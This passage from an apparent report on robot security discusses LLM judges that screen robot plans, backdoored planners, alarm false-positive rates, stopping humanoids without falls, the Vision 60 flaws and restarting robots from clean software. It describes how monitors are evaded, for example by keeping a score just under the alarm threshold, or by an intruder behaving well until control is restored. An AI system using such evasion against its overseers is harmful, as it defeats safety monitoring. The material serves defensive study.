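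| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these models, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised far more false alarms. The judges rated harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin or turning on a second light, as suspicious when assessing them one at a time. They also treated wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as malicious.

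PROTEA was more useful with three other models. Given the whole plan at once, LLaMA 3.3-70B caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. Checking each step raised these rates considerably, especially for the hardest plans. A developer therefore has to test both methods with the model it chooses as judge. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might do better with either method.

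Precision would also be much lower in a real home, where nearly all plans are harmless. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful and the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, the owner would get about 50 false alarms for every real one.

Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from their group's own backdoored planners. The harmful behaviours they inserted covered fire, electricity, property damage, animals, lost items and contamination, but not attacks on people. A capable judge should recognise that cutting a hand is harmful, but this is a guess. The paper's robot demonstration shows that an arm can carry out a harmful plan, in this case throwing away a container of medicine, but it doesn't show the judge stopping the plan.

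PROTEA also needs a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. If an intruder controls the camera software and labels a bottle of bleach as water, the judge may approve a harmful plan. PROTEA can make two requests to a language model for each step, so a 20-step plan might need about 40. The paper doesn't report how long this takes. Many vision-language-action models turn images directly into movements without producing a written plan to check.

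Other plan checks use written rules. Altaweel and colleagues describe RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the objects around the robot and removes unsafe plans. They argue that such rules take expert knowledge and often don't work in new settings. For a few very dangerous actions, though, writing a rule may be easier than testing a judge. A kitchen robot could refuse to use a knife on anything that isn't on a list of foods. That rule would have blocked the last step of the apple demonstration if the robot had identified the hand correctly.

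### Telling an attack from a failure

*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that robots often behave unusually without failing, which causes many false alarms. Even when something is clearly wrong, a single reading rarely shows whether anyone caused it. For example, if a wheel has worn down by 4 per cent but the robot still calculates its speed from the original size, the reading at 1 metre per second is about 0.04 metres per second too high. The stealthy attack on the CUSUM test produces the same error.

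The history of a signal is more informative. A wheel wears down over months, and the error it causes grows with speed. An attacker's offset may appear within a second, or only on certain routes. The comparisons below are inferences from how these faults and attacks work:

| Signal | Points to a failure | Points to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant speed error | It grew slowly and changes with speed | It began suddenly after a new connection or program |
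| High motor current | The joint is hot or the load is heavy | An unexpected program is sending motor commands |
| Sensors disagree | One lens is dirty, or the room has glass walls | Several sensors became wrong together but still agree with one another |
| Score stays just below the alarm threshold | Unlikely, because ordinary noise varies | Someone may know the threshold |
| Repeated AI answers disagree | The object is new or partly hidden | Weak evidence by itself |
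| Harmful plan | Similar requests also produce bad plans | Removing one word or image makes the plan normal |

Combining physical signals with those from the computer and network usually gives the strongest evidence of an attack. A speed error alone could come from a worn wheel. If the error began two seconds after another program started publishing on the speed topic, an attack is much more likely. Active tests like the one Tian and colleagues propose can show that a sensor is wrong, but a sensor that is broken rather than attacked might fail the same test.

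When an arm is about to hit someone, the robot has to prevent the collision whether the cause is a fault or a break-in. The cause matters when someone decides which data to trust next. After an ordinary lidar fault, the robot can probably rely on its other sensors and accept commands from its usual control station, but an intruder may have changed those sensors' readings or taken over the control station.

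The cause of an alarm also matters for repairs and for other robots. Replacing a sensor won't remove an intruder, and a restart may clear a software fault but leave a backdoored model in place. If the cause is a poisoned add-on rather than a worn wheel, every robot that received the same update may have it. To identify the cause, engineers need the original sensor readings, commands and AI inputs from before the alarm.

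## What a robot should do after an alarm

Most alarms on a working robot will be false, because attacks are rare and monitors check constantly. In a fleet of 100 robots, monitors that each check once a second make 8.64 million checks a day. If 0.01 per cent of those checks wrongly raise an alarm, staff get 864 false alarms a day, or one every 100 seconds. Even when allowed that false-alarm rate, Puccetti and colleagues' detector missed most of the attacks specific to ROS 2.

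A more tolerable target might be one false alarm per robot per month. Each robot undergoes about 2.6 million checks in 30 days, so the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 4 in every 10 million checks. Even then, the fleet would produce 100 false alarms a month. If someone broke into one robot a year, staff would have to pick out that alarm from 1,200 false ones.

### Waiting for a second sign

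Requiring two bad checks in a row before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If errors at successive checks were independent, a monitor with an error rate of 0.01 per cent would make two in a row only once in 100 million checks, and the fleet would have a false alarm about every 12 days instead of every 100 seconds.

The extra check delays a real alarm by at least a second, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres. The delay is longer if the attack is hard to detect. A monitor that detects a continuing attack in half of its checks needs two checks on average to detect it once but six to detect it twice in a row, and a brief attack may be over by then.

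Successive errors are rarely independent, though. A crowd that triggers a false alarm will probably still be there a second later. If each false alarm had a 50 per cent chance of recurring at the next check, requiring two in a row would leave 432 false alarms a day, and requiring three would leave 216. To do much better, the monitor would have to wait longer than the disturbance usually lasts.

The robot can also wait until two different monitors raise an alarm. Suppose a network monitor and a motion monitor each give a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks. If their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm at once in one check in a million, or about nine times a day across the fleet. Joint false alarms could be more frequent, though, because an overloaded processor can delay messages and make the robot's movements uneven, which would set off both monitors.

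Safety engineers allow for shared causes like this when they duplicate a part. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conservative calculation that assumes 10 per cent of failures affect both copies at once. If a tenth of the two monitors' false alarms coincided, the fleet would have about 870 simultaneous false alarms a day, a hundred times the estimate for independent errors. The 10 per cent figure comes from safety hardware and is only a rough guide to monitors. An owner can measure the real overlap by running both monitors for a few weeks without letting them control anything.

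Requiring two monitors to agree also makes attacks easier to hide, since an intruder has to fool only one of them. A robot should therefore act on a single weak signal when the response does little harm, and require more evidence before a drastic response.

### Seven responses compared

No published standard says which alarm justifies which response. The comparison below is a judgement based on how the attacks and monitors work:

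| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event and tell someone | Any unusual reading | Wasted time, and staff who start to ignore alarms |
| Limit speed | One signal that persists, such as a growing position error | Slower work |
| Cut one component's network access | A signal that points to that component, such as a chatbot opening a shell | A lost feature, or lost control if the component carries the operator's commands |
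| Switch to a safe controller | An unsafe or late command, whatever caused it | An interrupted task |
| Restart from a clean image | Strong evidence of altered software, once the robot is in a stable position | Lost working time and lost evidence in memory |
| Stop | Immediate danger to a person, or two independent signs that an intruder controls the motion | A blocked corridor, a dropped load or a fall |
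| Isolate the fleet | The same sign on several robots, or proof that a shared key or update is bad | All remote work ends, and operators lose their camera views |

The right choice also depends on what could happen if the robot did nothing. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the harm from ignoring a real attack and F the harm from responding to a false alarm. If the response would prevent the attack's harm completely, it is worthwhile when:

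p > F ÷ (F + M)

If ignoring an attack would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, stopping is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. In the fleet with 1,200 false alarms for every real one, the chance is about 0.08 per cent, so a lone alarm would not justify a stop. It could justify a speed limit, which does much less harm if the alarm is false. A lone alarm that an arm is about to hit someone could justify a stop, because ignoring a real one would do very great harm and the robot has no time to collect more evidence.

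A speed limit reduces the distance a robot covers before anyone can intervene. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That limit is for ordinary operation, but a robot could adopt it everywhere after a weak alarm. If it took 1.3 seconds to react and stop, it would travel at most 0.65 metres, compared with 1.95 metres at 1.5 metres per second. The limit has to be enforced outside the suspect component, or an intruder in that component could remove it.

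A safe controller can respond differently to different alarms. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated two small delivery robots with three monitors. A robot waited if it was about to collide with the other, skipped to the next destination if its route led outside the permitted area, and drove to a charger if its battery was low. A robot can't wait and drive to a charger at the same time, so the researchers had to rank the alarms by hand, with collisions first, then the boundary, then the battery. A robot with dozens of monitors would need a much longer ranking.

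### Why cutting power can make a humanoid fall

Cutting the power is a dependable response on a typical industrial arm. The brakes engage and hold the arm in place, so it stays safe without any working software. Nesti and colleagues' wheeled rover could also simply stop. But a humanoid needs its controller to keep correcting its balance to stay upright, so it falls if the motors lose power while it is walking.

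*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. A robot of that size could fall and trap a child or a pet underneath it. Locking the joints doesn't reliably prevent a fall, because the locked pose may be unbalanced. Independent brakes like those in Jiao therefore suit a fixed arm much better than a walking robot.

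An abrupt halt with the power on can also make a robot fall. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but if the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Braking too hard can push it further off balance than its controller can correct. Ding and colleagues conclude that a humanoid should stop as quickly as it can without losing its balance, which takes longer at some points in a step than at others.

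Researchers tested a controlled stop on a Unitree G1 EDU that carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses a line of beams, covered the open side. A certified safety controller outside the robot sent stop commands by radio, and the robot was also meant to stop if it lost contact. The researchers broke the link in four ways, three times each, using methods such as switching off the wireless access point. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

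That is a good result for a small test, but a second is a long time when a person is near the robot. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person could cover almost 1.8 metres, more than the cell's shorter side, at the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second assumed in the standard for placing light curtains. The estimate uses the longest radio delay they measured, 39 milliseconds. If a stop order took the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

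The test also assumed that the robot's software was working. On the G1, the program that received the stop order ran in a container on the ordinary Linux computer, alongside the balance software. An intruder with root access to that computer could presumably make the program ignore the order. Cutting the power would stop the intruder, but the robot would fall. A balancing robot therefore needs a protected partition more than an arm does, and the partition has to contain the balance controller and its sensors as well as a stop function.

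### What the humanoid safety standards cover

Existing robot safety standards mostly assume a machine with a fixed or stable base. Manufacturers also have to show how rarely a safety function fails. Ding and colleagues use a conventional emergency-stop system for comparison. Two monitored switches cut the power, and the system has an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a humanoid's balance software. Prather and Keller say that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall on a slippery floor without any part failing.

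Their report suggests that when a person comes close, a humanoid should put both feet down, stay almost motionless, and choose a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. As an illustration rather than a proposed rule, they describe a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction it is moving.

An international standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, is still a committee draft. According to ISO, it covers machines with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year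 timeline, so the standard is unlikely to appear before mid-2028. According to the proposal for the standard, published by the British standards body BSI, such machines were already in use.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could check whether it can stop safely before it tries to. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 humanoid that picked up an object from a conveyor and carried it elsewhere. They took moments from recordings of the task, simulated a stop from each, and labelled the moment safe if the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. The network learned to predict this label from the robot's current state.

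The alarm threshold determined which mistakes the network made in simulation:

| Threshold | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 1.1% |

On five new runs with a real G1, the monitor recognised 94.1 per cent of unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of safe ones. At one check a second, that would be a false alarm about every three seconds of safe operation. Sun and colleagues want the monitor to stop the robot before it reaches a position from which it can't stop safely, but with this many false alarms the robot would rarely finish a job. The prediction is more useful for timing a stop that something else has ordered. If that alarm is not urgent, the robot could finish putting down an object first.

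Most unsafe moments in the simulation came during picking and placing, when the robot's arms hit something while its legs stood still, so the results provide less evidence about falls. When the researchers made the simulated floor grippier, the robot tripped as it braked, and the monitor recognised 74.7 per cent of unsafe moments, down from 88.8 per cent.

Recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states is not enough to show that the monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety rating, although Sun and colleagues argue that it is. The figure is for accuracy on simulated examples and is not a measured rate of dangerous failures. The threshold that reached 99 per cent also flagged 38 per cent of safe moments. Ding and colleagues, three of whom helped to develop the monitor, write more cautiously that it does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

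### When the attacker wants the robot to stop

Automatic responses give an attacker a new way to disrupt a robot. Someone who knows that a robot stops when an unfamiliar program joins its network can stop it by connecting a laptop. This is a serious objection where stopping is dangerous. A drone can't safely stop its motors in the air, and a robot that halts in a fire exit may block people's escape.

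Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 had a more direct weakness. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three flaws linked to version 5.5.0 of its mobile app:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras and send the Play, Pause, Stop and emergency-stop commands without logging in.
- A modified app could join the operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot.
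- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

INCIBE rates the severity of the first and third flaws at 8.7 out of 10 and the second at 7.7. Its record for the first, *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. In October 2025, INCIBE had already published one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version of the Vision 60's software, in an advisory also titled *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported no fix for the three newer flaws.

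A robot shouldn't require a password for every stop. Factories put large red buttons on machines so that anyone nearby can stop them at once. A button on the robot's body needs no login, because only someone within reach can press it. A stop command sent by radio can come from much farther away, so the robot should verify that it comes from an authorised remote control or safety system. The Vision 60's third flaw also shows that the operator must be able to stop the robot when an attacker has taken over the usual connection. A separate radio link for the stop would help, provided that it doesn't depend on the same Wi-Fi or software.

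Authentication can't prevent jamming. If a robot stops when it loses contact, as the G1 did in Ding and colleagues' test, anyone who can block its radio signal can stop it. But if it kept going, its operator might not be able to control it. For most ground robots near people, stopping unnecessarily is less harmful than that. A drone could instead land or fly home, using sensors and a route that the attacker can't change.

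Owners can also limit how much an attacker gains from triggering a false alarm. An alarm on one robot should affect only that robot unless there is evidence of a shared cause. Otherwise, someone with one laptop could halt all 100 robots. If a robot's first response is to slow down, a false alarm delays the work but doesn't stop it.

### Restarting from clean software

Slowing or stopping a robot doesn't remove an intruder, but restarting it can if the robot loads its software from a copy that the intruder couldn't alter. Restarting also erases whatever is in memory, so the robot should first send its logs and, if possible, a copy of the suspect program's memory to another computer.

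Some researchers have proposed restarting robots on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) describes the method for a drone:

1. The drone starts with its network connection off and saves a clean copy of its running software in protected memory.
2. It connects to the network and carries on with its mission, during which an attacker might break in.
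3. A protected timer, which the attacker can't change, triggers a return to the clean copy.
4. The drone disconnects, checks that it is flying safely towards its last saved target, and then resumes the mission.

An attacker could control the drone during the connected period and while the software is being replaced. The longest time under unknown control is therefore:

T(unknown) = T(mission) + T(rollback)

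Engineers have to keep each cycle of connected work and rollback shorter than the time an attacker would need to do irreversible damage. Suppose a wheeled robot can travel at 1 metre per second and the nearest staircase is 10 metres away. With 8 seconds of connected work and a 1-second rollback, an intruder could drive it 9 metres, just short of the stairs. The robot would also spend at least a ninth of its time on rollbacks.

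This method has no false alarms, and an intruder can't avoid it by staying below a threshold. But the flaw that let the intruder in remains after each restart, so the same attack may work again. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) calculates how long a machine can safely run between restarts of the whole system. The interruption hardly matters for a slow system such as a heating controller, but matters more for an aircraft, which can quickly become unstable.

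A humanoid is more like the aircraft, because its balance controller has to act hundreds of times a second, while a full Linux computer may take tens of seconds to start. The robot would have to sit or lie down before restarting, or keep its balance controller running in a separate partition while the AI partition restarted. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues' safe controller could take over within one 4-millisecond cycle, so it could in principle have kept the rod upright during such a restart, but they did not test this.

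*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, recommends measuring recovery by how often a fallback routine succeeds after a deliberately introduced fault, and how long it takes. By that measure, the G1's 12 successful stops, each in 1.3 seconds or less, are useful evidence of how it handles a lost connection. They don't cover recovery from a break-in, which would also require removing the intruder and returning the robot to work.

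### Who approves a return to work

Machine safety standards forbid an automatic restart after an emergency stop. In Ding and colleagues' cell, the robot stayed still until an operator had cleared the area or released the emergency-stop button, and then confirmed the restart on a control panel. Shivakumar and colleagues' software could return control to the main controller automatically once the danger had passed. Automatic return is reasonable after a near miss with a wall, but not after a suspected break-in, because an intruder could behave well until the AI regained control.

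An operator beside the robot can see whether anyone is in the way but usually can't tell whether its software has been tampered with. After a suspected break-in, a second person should therefore confirm that the robot is running approved software and that someone has closed the route the attacker used. If the cause was an update shared by several robots, the owner could return one to work and watch it before returning the others.

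The approval to resume needs as much protection as the stop command. On the Vision 60, anyone on the internal Wi-Fi could send the Play command as well as the emergency stop, so a stranger might have been able to set the robot moving again after its operator had paused it.
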